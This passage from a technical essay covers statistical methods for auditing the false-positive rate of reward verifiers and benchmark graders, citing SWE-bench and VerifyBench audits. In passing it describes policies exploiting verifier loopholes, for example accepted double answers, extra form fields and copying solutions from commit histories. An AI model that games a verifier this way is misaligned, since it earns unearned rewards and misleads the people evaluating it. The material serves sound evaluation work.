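| 0 | 3.9% | 45% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 14% |
| 3 or more | 7.2% or higher | 5% |

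The last column assumes the true FPR of 1% in that stratum. Each ordinary false positive adds 450 to the numerator, which raises the FPR by 1.1 points, and the audit could find none, one or two by chance alone. Each accepted exploit match adds only 5, so if the verifier had accepted all 180 wrong exploit matches instead of 144, the overall FPR would have risen by 0.4 points.

The ordinary stratum accounts for about 86% of the estimated variance of the weighted FPR. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 7.4%. An auditor who wants to narrow this interval has to label more ordinary rollouts, even though the verifier graded almost all of them correctly. Labeling more exploit matches would help the auditor understand how the verifier fails, but would hardly improve the estimate of its representative FPR.

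### Dividing the labels among the strata

How many labels each stratum should get is easiest to work out for the share of all rollouts that the verifier wrongly accepts, which is 1.98% in the example. The variance of the stratified estimate is the sum, over the strata, of

W² × r × (1 − r) / n,

where W is the stratum's share of the population, r is the share of its rollouts that are wrong and accepted, and n is the number of labels it gets. The three values of r are 0.4%, 10% and 72%. With 200 labels in each stratum, the standard error is 0.45 points. A simple random sample of 600 has a standard error of 0.57 points, so in this case enrichment makes the representative estimate more precise as well as finding more failures.

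Neyman allocation divides the labels among the strata so as to minimise the variance. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to W × √(r × (1 − r)), so a stratum gets more if it is large or if its results vary a lot. The three products are 0.057, 0.027 and 0.0045, so the 600 labels are split into about 386, 183 and 31. This reduces the standard error to 0.36 points. A random sample would need nearly 1,500 labels to match it.

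The next table compares four ways of spending 600 labels. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Labels (ordinary, borderline, exploit matches) | Share wrongly accepted | FPR | TPR | False positives expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.97 | 12 |
| 540, 54, 6 (in proportion to size) | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 12 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 165 |
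| 386, 183, 31 (Neyman) | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 42 |

The equal split is designed to find false positives, and it estimates TPR less precisely than a random sample would. Most of the verifier's false negatives are in the ordinary stratum, which holds 54,000 correct rollouts, and the equal split takes only 200 labels from it. Neyman allocation gives the best representative estimates of the four, but the equal split finds four times as many false positives (last column), so someone who mainly wants to repair the verifier may reasonably prefer it.

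Enrichment also reduces precision when the strata are unrelated to the errors. If the verifier wrongly accepted 1.98% of the rollouts in every stratum, the equal split would have a standard error of 0.89 points, against 0.57 for a random sample, because two thirds of the labels would go to a tenth of the population.

Neyman allocation depends on the values of r, which the audit is supposed to discover, but a small pilot can supply rough estimates. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, warns that the auditor must fix such an allocation from pilot data, not the final results. For example, an auditor who adds ordinary rollouts until one false positive turns up would bias the rate in the ordinary stratum upwards. Giving every stratum a minimum number of labels is also sensible, since a pilot of 20 rollouts may show no errors in a stratum that has many.

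Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, got their rough values without gold labels. They wanted to estimate a large model's accuracy on a benchmark by checking only some of its answers. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times, sorted the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers varied in meaning, and used the agreement in each stratum to predict how mixed the larger model's results would be there. They then drew questions at random within each stratum and weighted the results.

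Because the benchmarks came with answers, Liu and colleagues could repeat the draw 3,000 times and compare each estimate with the true accuracy. To match the precision of random sampling, their method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), 266 instead of 340 on MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning), 22 instead of 30 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 68 instead of 80 on MMBench (images and text). On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels.

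They also tested the allocation separately from the strata on MMLU-Redux. The mean squared error was 90.9% of that under random sampling with equal allocation, 91.4% with proportional allocation, 83.7% with their allocation and 82.8% with true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the answers. At 100 labels their method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum by five points, so differences of that size are probably noise.

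Liu and colleagues' formula adds a constant 0.75 to each stratum's predicted variability, which can't exceed 0.5, so no question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to enter the sample as any other. In the verifier example, Neyman allocation makes an exploit match seven times as likely to enter as an ordinary rollout. The larger ratio can save more labels when the strata predict errors well, but it does more damage when they don't.

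### Why the effective sample size misleads

Survey software often reports an effective sample size for weighted data, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the equal split this gives 100,000² / 40,910,000, or 244. That figure understates the precision of the 600 labels and wrongly suggests that the enrichment was a mistake. Based on the standard errors in the table above, a simple random sample would need about 976 labels to match the equal split for the share wrongly accepted, about 900 for FPR and about 370 for TPR.

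Kish's formula uses only the weights and is correct when they are unrelated to the outcome. If every stratum had the same 1.98% rate, the standard error would be 0.89 points, exactly what 244 random labels would produce. But auditors enrich a sample because they expect some strata to contain more errors. In the example, nearly all the heavily weighted ordinary rollouts have the same outcome (no false positive), so 200 of them are enough to estimate their small contribution fairly well. The auditor should calculate the standard error of each rate directly, and use Kish's figure to see how imprecise the estimate would be if the strata turned out not to predict errors.

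### Confidence intervals for a stratified audit

The bootstrap is the simplest way to get an interval for a weighted ratio. It treats the labelled sample as if it were the population, draws many new samples from it, and observes how much the estimate varies. For a stratified audit the steps are:

1. Within each stratum, draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as the audit had, keeping all the labelled rollouts of each task drawn.
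2. Rescale the weights so that they again add up to the size of each stratum.
3. Recalculate FPR, TPR and precision.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each rate.

Resampling within strata preserves the design, because the auditor chose how many outputs to take from each stratum. Resampling whole tasks accounts for errors that cluster by prompt. If tasks often have rollouts in more than one stratum, it is better to draw whole tasks from the entire audit and then carry out step 2, because drawing from each stratum separately would treat errors on the same task as unrelated. *Dear Algo* follows this general approach, using 10,000 resamples that keep the strata fixed and group records by user.

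The bootstrap fails when a stratum contains no errors, since resampling can't create one. If the audit had found no false positives among the 80 wrong ordinary rollouts, the bootstrap interval for the overall FPR would have been about 2.8% to 5.0%. But by the rule of three, the FPR among ordinary rollouts could be as high as 3/80, which would make the overall FPR 7.2% even with the other two strata at their measured rates.

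Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating an interval, so 0 out of 80 becomes 1 out of 82 and the estimated variance is no longer zero. *Dear Algo* instead uses an exact binomial interval for its one zero count.

*CleanScore* derives an interval for stratified audits from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values. The interval holds at any sample size without assumptions about the errors, but it is too wide to be much use here. For the share of rollouts wrongly accepted, the equal split of 600 labels would give a margin of 8.7 points either side of an estimate of about 2%. The margin depends on the weights in the same way as Kish's formula.

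### Choosing outputs one at a time

Strata are a coarse tool, because every output in a stratum has the same chance of selection. Importance sampling gives each output its own probability, still with inverse weights. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the probabilities that minimise the variance when the target is the F-measure, a combination of precision and recall. Marchant and Rubinstein set out the formula, and its version for recall can be turned into one for FPR by exchanging the correct and wrong outputs. The chance of selecting an output should then be proportional to

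√(chance that the output is wrong) × (1 − FPR if the verifier accepted it, or FPR if the verifier rejected it).

With an FPR of 5%, an accepted output should be 19 times as likely to enter the audit as an equally suspicious rejected one. Suspicious acceptances are the potential false positives, and there are few of them, so labeling one reduces uncertainty more than labeling a suspicious rejection does.

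The formula requires the FPR and the chance that each output is wrong, neither of which the auditor knows. Marchant and Rubinstein's method, OASIS, starts from rough guesses and revises them after each label. The formula also gives an output no chance of selection if the current guess is that it can't be wrong, so further labelling would never reveal that the guess was mistaken. OASIS therefore makes a small share of its draws at random from the whole population. In the experiments that share was one in 1,000, so an unexpected error could count up to 1,000 times as much as it would in a random sample.

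Marchant and Rubinstein tested OASIS on entity resolution (deciding whether two database records describe the same thing), where matching pairs are extremely rare. Over 1,000 runs of each method on each dataset, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than the alternatives when there were about 3,000 non-matches for every match. All the methods did about equally well on a dataset with equal numbers of matches and non-matches. Savings near 83% are therefore unlikely in a verifier audit where 40% of rollouts are wrong, but the savings should grow late in training, when wrong rollouts become scarce.

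Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same idea to the accuracy of machine-learning models in general. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how badly the first will do on each unlabelled example, and examples with a higher predicted error get a higher chance of selection. Each label can improve the next prediction. Since the pool shrinks as labelling proceeds, the weights need an adjustment. If the m-th of M labels comes from a pool of N examples and had probability q of selection at that step, its weight is

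1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

When every remaining example is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. Without the weights, Kossen and colleagues' estimates clearly overstated the models' errors, the same bias as in an enriched audit. With the weights, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image datasets and about half as many on a harder one, CIFAR-100.

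Reweighting a sample chosen by model uncertainty did worse than random sampling in one experiment. The researchers trained an image classifier on only 250 images, then used its own uncertainty to decide which examples to label. The classifier was confidently wrong about some examples, so those had a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight when they were selected. A random forest, a much simpler type of model, worked better for choosing examples because it made different mistakes. By the same reasoning, an auditor should not rely on a judge model's own confidence to find its errors.

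Individual probabilities may be harder to get right for language models. Berrada and colleagues extended active testing to these models in 2025, without retraining the surrogate after each label. Liu and colleagues adapted that version to models that write out full answers and found that it failed to beat random sampling on any of their four benchmarks, even with a better measure of uncertainty. They attribute the failure to the individual weights, which magnify every case where the surrogate's uncertainty is low and the larger model's is high. Their stratified method used the same uncertainty signal and reduced the number of labels needed. For most verifier audits, a few strata with sensible minimum sizes are safer than individual probabilities.

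### Adding the verdicts of a second grader

A cheap second grader, usually another language model, can help even when nobody trusts it enough to replace the gold labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the second grader on every output and uses the gold labels to correct its average. Let f be 1 if the second grader thinks that the verifier wrongly accepted an output and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same judgement according to the gold label. For a weighted audit of N outputs, the estimated share wrongly accepted is

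(sum of f over all N outputs + weighted sum of (y − f) over the labelled outputs) / N.

For example, if the second grader flags 3,000 of the 100,000 rollouts and the weighted sum of the differences is −930, the estimate is 2,070, or 2.07%. The correction removes the second grader's bias however inaccurate the grader is. A good grader rarely differs from the gold labels, so the correction is small and varies little from sample to sample. In 2024, Zrnic and Candès combined this estimate with active selection and called the method active inference. The auditor labels more of the outputs that the second grader is likely to get wrong and weights them accordingly.

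Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what the second grader can save. If ρ is the correlation between its scores and the gold scores, the gold labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, even with unlimited free verdicts. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the gold scores no more often than the model under evaluation is correct (and at least half the time). Under that condition, a judge can at best halve the number of gold labels required.

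In a verifier audit, the "model under evaluation" is the verifier. The verifier in the example gives the right verdict on 96% of rollouts, so a second grader that is no more accurate can at most double the effective number of gold labels when the auditor estimates the verifier's overall accuracy. The gain may be much smaller. If the second grader is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, ρ² is 0.21 and the factor is 1.27, which saves about a fifth of the labels. Model judges tend to share mistakes, which would reduce the saving further.

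Dorner and colleagues' experimental results match the theory. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the best possible factor was usually below two and often well below it. It exceeded two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to unbiased estimates from uniform samples, so stratified sampling might do somewhat better. It also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than the task the verifier is scored on. For example, a second grader that runs a far more thorough test suite than the verifier does could save more than half the labels.

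Three papers from 2026 refine the method. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time, so its method trains a classifier to predict where the two will agree and uses that prediction to filter the model's judgements. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows how to calculate the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error once a model's ratings are available. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that reliable results require continued human labelling unless the judge is perfect, although a better judge allows a lower rate of labelling.

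The usual intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an auditor who checks the results after every batch and stops once the interval looks narrow enough needs a different kind. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, even if earlier results determine which outputs to label next. The method estimates the population average of a human label, so it can directly estimate the share of all rollouts that are wrongly accepted. FPR is a ratio of two such averages and would need an extra step.

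## Cases that cannot be reweighted

Constructed and replayed cases have no known sampling probability, so auditors cannot apply inverse-probability weighting to them. Any weight an auditor gives them is invented, so any error rate that includes them depends on an invented number.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a developer can compute exactly how likely the current policy is to write a constructed case, but that probability is nearly useless for reweighting the case. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the policy's everyday outputs have probabilities just as small. The probability that matters for training is that of writing any output that triggers the same fault, which is a sum over an enormous number of texts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) met this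 problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they forecast how often models would give dangerous instructions. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which they acknowledge misses the same instructions in a different word order.

The sum may also be effectively zero. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can find instances too rare to occur in use. The WorkArena loophole that Abrich found, for example, has no effect on a run in which the policy never fills in an extra field on a form.

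There are four ways to get some information about frequency anyway. They are set out below from the strongest to the weakest.

### Counting a pattern in the policy's logs

The best option is to turn the case into a class. The auditor writes down the feature that fools the verifier, searches the policy's log for outputs with that feature, and labels a random sample of the matches. The share of all rollouts that the verifier wrongly accepts in this class is

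(matches / rollouts in the log) × (share of labelled matches that are wrong and accepted).

Suppose a constructed case shows that an answer checker accepts a response with two different final answers if either is right. The auditor searches 100,000 rollouts, finds 400 with two final answers, and labels 100 of them. Of those 100, 30 are wrong but were accepted. This error therefore affects about 0.4% × 30%, or 0.12%, of all rollouts, which is about 120 undeserved rewards, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 150.

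The constructed case contributes only the pattern. Both numbers come from the log, and the success rate of the constructed cases plays no part.

A pattern can be a property that a language model judges, as well as a string of characters. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that even "writes buggy code" becomes a formal property if it means that GPT-4 answers yes to a fixed question about the code. Such a filter will produce false positives, but labelling a sample of the matches corrects for them. For software agents, the pattern can be an action. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A developer could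 look for this by searching agents' logs for commands that read the history.

If a search finds no matches in 100,000 independent rollouts, the rule of three puts the fault's frequency below about 3 in 100,000, provided the search pattern catches every variant of the fault. If the pattern catches only half of the fault's occurrences, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. If the 100,000 rollouts are instead eight from each of 12,500 prompts, and the fault depends entirely on the prompt, the limit is 3 in 12,500, or 24 in 100,000. These limits apply only to the checkpoint that produced the rollouts, so a later checkpoint needs a new search.

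### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A log with no matches for a kind of case puts an upper limit on how often that kind of case occurs, but doesn't provide an estimate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand rollouts typically contained no insecure comparison, and measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning by direct counting took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total.

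Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples, mostly by importance sampling. The auditor samples from a modified model that produces the failure often, then weights each failure by p/q, where p is its probability under the original policy and q is its probability under the modified model. This avoids the problem with exact texts because only the ratio matters. A failure with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ under the policy and 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ under the modified model gets a weight of 1/1,000.

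Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can produce an estimate in this way, as long as the ratio can be calculated. A case that someone edited by hand has no q. A replayed exploit could have a q if the old checkpoint still exists and the developer kept every rollout from a known number of random draws, but an archive of memorable failures does not meet that condition.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often each of 256 chosen tokens would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input, while each method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the models' internal activations, and those beat ordinary random sampling.

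However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They add that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no trigger and returns zero. Their method searches the model's activations instead of its inputs. It often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more. These tests also used small transformers.

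Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models and asked instead how bad the worst of many future prompts will be. For each prompt they measured the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all their settings the figure was 72%, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50.

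These results concern single fixed sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of the whole class of useful answers, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But they measured each probability from only 100 to 500 sampled outputs, so they could observe only behaviours far more common than 1 in 100,000. They also assumed that future prompts resemble past ones and that the model stays the same, but reinforcement learning changes the model and may make a rewarded fault more common.

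Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model's sampled answers to a fixed prompt would be harmful. They altered the model's internal activations to make harm more likely, then reweighted the results. On 313 harmful requests and five models, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

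An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 in the most harmful rewording. An auditor therefore has to average over prompts as they occur in training, rather than rely on the one prompt where somebody found the exploit.

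Importance sampling also requires that the modified source can produce every output that matters. Reichherzer and colleagues tested cases where it rarely does, using a method called ALE. ALE compares a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning and shifts them back past their original values, so that the failure that fine-tuning suppressed becomes common. They estimated the original failure rate from one batch of 1,024 labelled rollouts in two ways, by extrapolating the trend in the failure rate and by reweighting the failures in the batch. The extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, including rates of a few in 100,000.

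The accuracy of the reweighted estimates depended on overlap, the share of the model's real failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified ones. The researchers calculated this for 12 targets. Where overlap was 90% or more, the reweighted estimates were between 0.70 and 1.55 times the direct count, including those from a rival way of choosing the modified model. For one target with no overlap, the estimate was 0.013 times the direct count, and its 95% interval (0.008 to 0.02 times) was too narrow to reveal the error. Calculating the overlap requires collecting the model's real failures by brute force, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. Extrapolation was much closer for that target, at 1.31 times the count, but was far off for others (0.12 and 5.03 times).

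Constructed cases are worse, because their overlap with the policy's failures is equally unknown and there is no ratio to correct them with. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a modified model by sampling only from the original and periodically moving the sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event.

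None of these experiments measured a verifier's errors. A developer usually has access to what the methods need, such as the model's weights and earlier checkpoints. But the developer should trust the results to within a factor of ten at best until a direct count on the same policy has confirmed one of them.

### Weighting by measured features

Sometimes the outputs come from the policy's log but someone picked them informally. The auditor can estimate the missing sampling probabilities by comparing the picked outputs with the whole log on features such as length, format, task difficulty and verdict. If the log has 10,000 long accepted rollouts and an engineer labelled 40 of them, each labelled rollout gets a weight of 250.

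This assumes that among outputs with the same features, the engineer's choice was unrelated to whether the verifier was wrong. Nobody can test this assumption from the labels, because the outputs that nobody picked have no labels. The assumption is also often false. If the engineer chose those 40 because they looked odd, and 12 turned out to be wrong, the weighted estimate is 3,000 wrong acceptances. If the engineer is good at spotting errors and the true rate in the group is 2%, the correct figure is 200.

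One way to report such data is to state a range for how strong the selection might have been. If the picked outputs were between one and 15 times as likely to be wrong as the group as a whole, the number of wrong acceptances is between 200 and 3,000. Labelling 100 random rollouts from the same group would narrow this range considerably, since about two would be wrong if the true rate is 2% and about 30 if it is 30%.

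Reweighting doesn't work for constructed cases, because an edited output may match thousands of logged outputs in length, format and difficulty and still contain a fault that none of them has.

### Bounds when part of the population was never sampled

An audit that left out part of the population can still bound the overall error rate. Suppose the audit covers a share s of the population and finds an error rate r there. The overall rate then lies between s × r, if the verifier makes no errors on the rest, and s × r + (1 − s), if it gets every remaining case wrong.

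OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the benchmark. If all the other 362 problems were faulty too, the share for the benchmark would be 88.8%, so the upper bound is barely informative.

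The lower bound also depends on which faults are counted. OpenAI's summary describes the 59.4% as tests that reject working solutions, but its breakdown lists 49 problems whose tests required particular implementation details, 26 whose tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and seven with miscellaneous faults. Counting only the 75 problems in the first two groups gives a lower bound of 15.0%.

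The 59.4% rate should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed. A test suite that rejects correct patches makes a problem look hard, so such suites should be much more common among these problems than among the other 362. Those 362 may still include faulty suites, since a model can pass one if it saw material about the problem in training. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks it considered almost impossible to this kind of exposure. As with hard prompts, selecting on failure also tends to miss tests that accept wrong patches.

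The share for the whole benchmark depends on a number that the audit did not measure:

| Faulty share of the other 362 problems | Faulty share of all 500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4% |
| 5% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 23.6% |
| 25% | 34.5% |
| 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 88.8% |

A small random sample would have greatly narrowed this range. If OpenAI had also reviewed a random 60 of the 362 and found no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate in that group would have been about 5%, and the overall share would have been between 16.4% and 20%.

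### How the SWE-bench Pro estimate differs

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The sample behind this estimate was selected differently, by an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Only those received a deeper review. Software agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI's percentages for SWE-bench Pro are shares of all 731 tasks, unlike the 59.4%.

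| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Lower bound for all tasks | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Upper bound for all tasks | 88.8% | 88.2% | 94.9% |

SWE-bench Pro has more faulty tasks on either common basis, although comparing the headline figures, 59.4% and 30%, would make it seem to have about half as many. The comparison on a common basis is still weak, because one audit covered only tasks that a model had failed and the other screened every task.

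The screening makes the SWE-bench Pro estimate more credible as a figure for the whole benchmark, but the 30% figure is still based on the assumption that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. If the filter missed faults in a tenth of them, the total would be 33% on the agents' count and 40% on the engineers'. There is some reason to think it missed a few, because the later revision of these 731 tasks repaired or removed 480, including at least 194 that the filter had not flagged. Some of those changes may have been minor.

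The engineers also worked only on flagged tasks, which may have made them more willing to report faults. Mixing in about 50 random unflagged tasks would have reduced this effect and measured how often the filter missed faulty tasks.

The filter could also find tests that accept incomplete work. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. These figures are shares of tasks, not false positive rates.

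### What an unweightable case establishes

One of the 138 audited problems requires changing pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it reads type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description. A correct patch that uses a different function name fails at the import, before the tests check its behavior.

This single example proves that the test suite rejects correct work. It also shows that the suite fails any solution that does not happen to use that name, and that the problem can be fixed by mentioning the name in the description or testing the diagrams instead. These findings do not depend on how many rollouts have lost a reward because of the problem.

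A constructed or replayed case provides the same kind of evidence if its gold label is sound and the current verifier still gets the case wrong. Edited outputs, such as Abrich's forms with one extra field, are especially useful for identifying triggers because the auditor knows exactly what changed.

If there isn't time to repair every fault, the auditor can rank them by how many matches each has in the policy's log. A fault with no matches can go to the bottom of the list but should stay there, because the policy may produce such an output later, and the verifier would then reward it.

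## Comparing verifiers on cases selected against one of them

Comparing two verifiers on an enriched set may reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary rollouts. But if the set consists of cases that one of them got wrong, that verifier will come last however good it is.

Suppose that verifiers A and B grade the same 100,000 rollouts, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
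| **A right** | 91,500 | 4,500 |
| **A wrong** | 2,500 | 1,500 |

A is right on 96% of the rollouts and B on 94%. On a set made of A's 4,000 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 62.5% (2,500/4,000). On a set made of B's 6,000 errors, B scores 0% and A scores 75%. The zeros are meaningless because any verifier scores 0% on a set of its own errors. The 62.5% is the share of A's errors that B judges correctly, which is useful to a developer who wants B as a second check on A's verdicts. It is not B's accuracy, because the set omits the 4,500 rollouts on which only B is wrong.

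Mistaken gold labels distort the comparison further. If 30% of A's apparent errors are labelling mistakes, as in the earlier example of false positives, then A was right on those cases, and another verifier is marked correct on them only when it is wrong. A perfect verifier would therefore score 70% on a set made up of A's apparent errors.

### Origin of the argument in benchmark design

Researchers who build language benchmarks ran into this problem first. When models began to score near the maximum on standard tests, some turned to adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that an existing model gets wrong. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that a new model can top such a benchmark by making different errors from the filtering model, even if it makes no fewer, because the filter removed the questions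 that would expose the new errors. They add in a footnote that anyone could test an imperfect model on a benchmark made entirely of its own errors.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four sets of questions, using each of 18 pretrained language models in turn as the adversary, the model the filter works against. The filter trains simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

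Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, partly because small differences matter more when every score is near chance.

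In Phang and colleagues' experiments, a model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary used to filter the cases came from the same pretrained model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. They trained the evaluated copy separately from the copy used as the filter, so the disadvantage extends to models closely related to the adversary. Cases selected against one judge are therefore likely to be unfair to other judges built on the same base model.

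The filter also favoured questions on which human labellers had disagreed, and stronger adversaries made this worse. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure a set's difficulty. They suggest that filtering with several different adversaries might spread the disadvantage, but it would not remove the contested labels.

### Cases on which five judges disagreed

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two test sets for verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. The main set, also called VerifyBench, has one correct and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions. For the second set, VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models produced about 1.45 million responses, and five language models judged them. The researchers kept the responses on which the judges split three to two and drew 2,000 of these, balanced across subjects and sources. At least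 two people labelled each one. Removing unsuitable cases left 1,000 responses, 291 correct and 709 wrong.

On every one of these responses, two or three of the five judges were right. The judges' average accuracy on their filtering verdicts must therefore be between 40% and 60%, even if they were right on 99% of the original 1.45 million responses. The table compares the published scores of the five judges with those of some verifiers that were not used in the filter.

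| Verifier | In the filter? | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.80% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 94.00% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 92.35% | 62.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Yes | 90.01% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 83.25% | 54.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.85% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 92.55% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 94.00% | 70.9% |
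| GPT-4o | No | 93.15% | 72.6% |
| math-verify | No | 66.95% | 76.0% |

The five filter judges average 91.1% on VerifyBench and 60.6% on VerifyBench-Hard, which is slightly above the 60% ceiling. The 60.6% corresponds to 3,028 correct verdicts out of 5,000, but at most 3,000 of the filtering verdicts can have been correct. At least 28 verdicts must therefore have changed from wrong to right between filtering and scoring.

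Verifiers outside the filter had no such ceiling. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same on VerifyBench, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 16 points on VerifyBench-Hard. Qwen3-8B beats the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B by 5.5 points on the hard set, although both score 94% on VerifyBench. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in skill. For example, gpt-oss-120b could be better at hard cases. GPT-4o was also outside the filter and scored only 72.6% on the hard set. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of a gap comes from skill and how much from selection, so VerifyBench-Hard should not be used to choose between a judge that took part in the filter and one that did not.

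The large share of wrong responses also affects the ranking. A verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, which is higher than four of the five filter judges. This helps explain why math-verify, the rule-based answer checker, improves from 66.95% to 76.0% on the harder set. If it accepted no wrong responses in either set, its TPR would have fallen from 34% to 18% even as its accuracy rose. The results table is a safer source for the scores than the paper's discussion, which gives 72.4% as the highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard although the table lists 87.9%.

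### Errors of the judges compared with independently built cases

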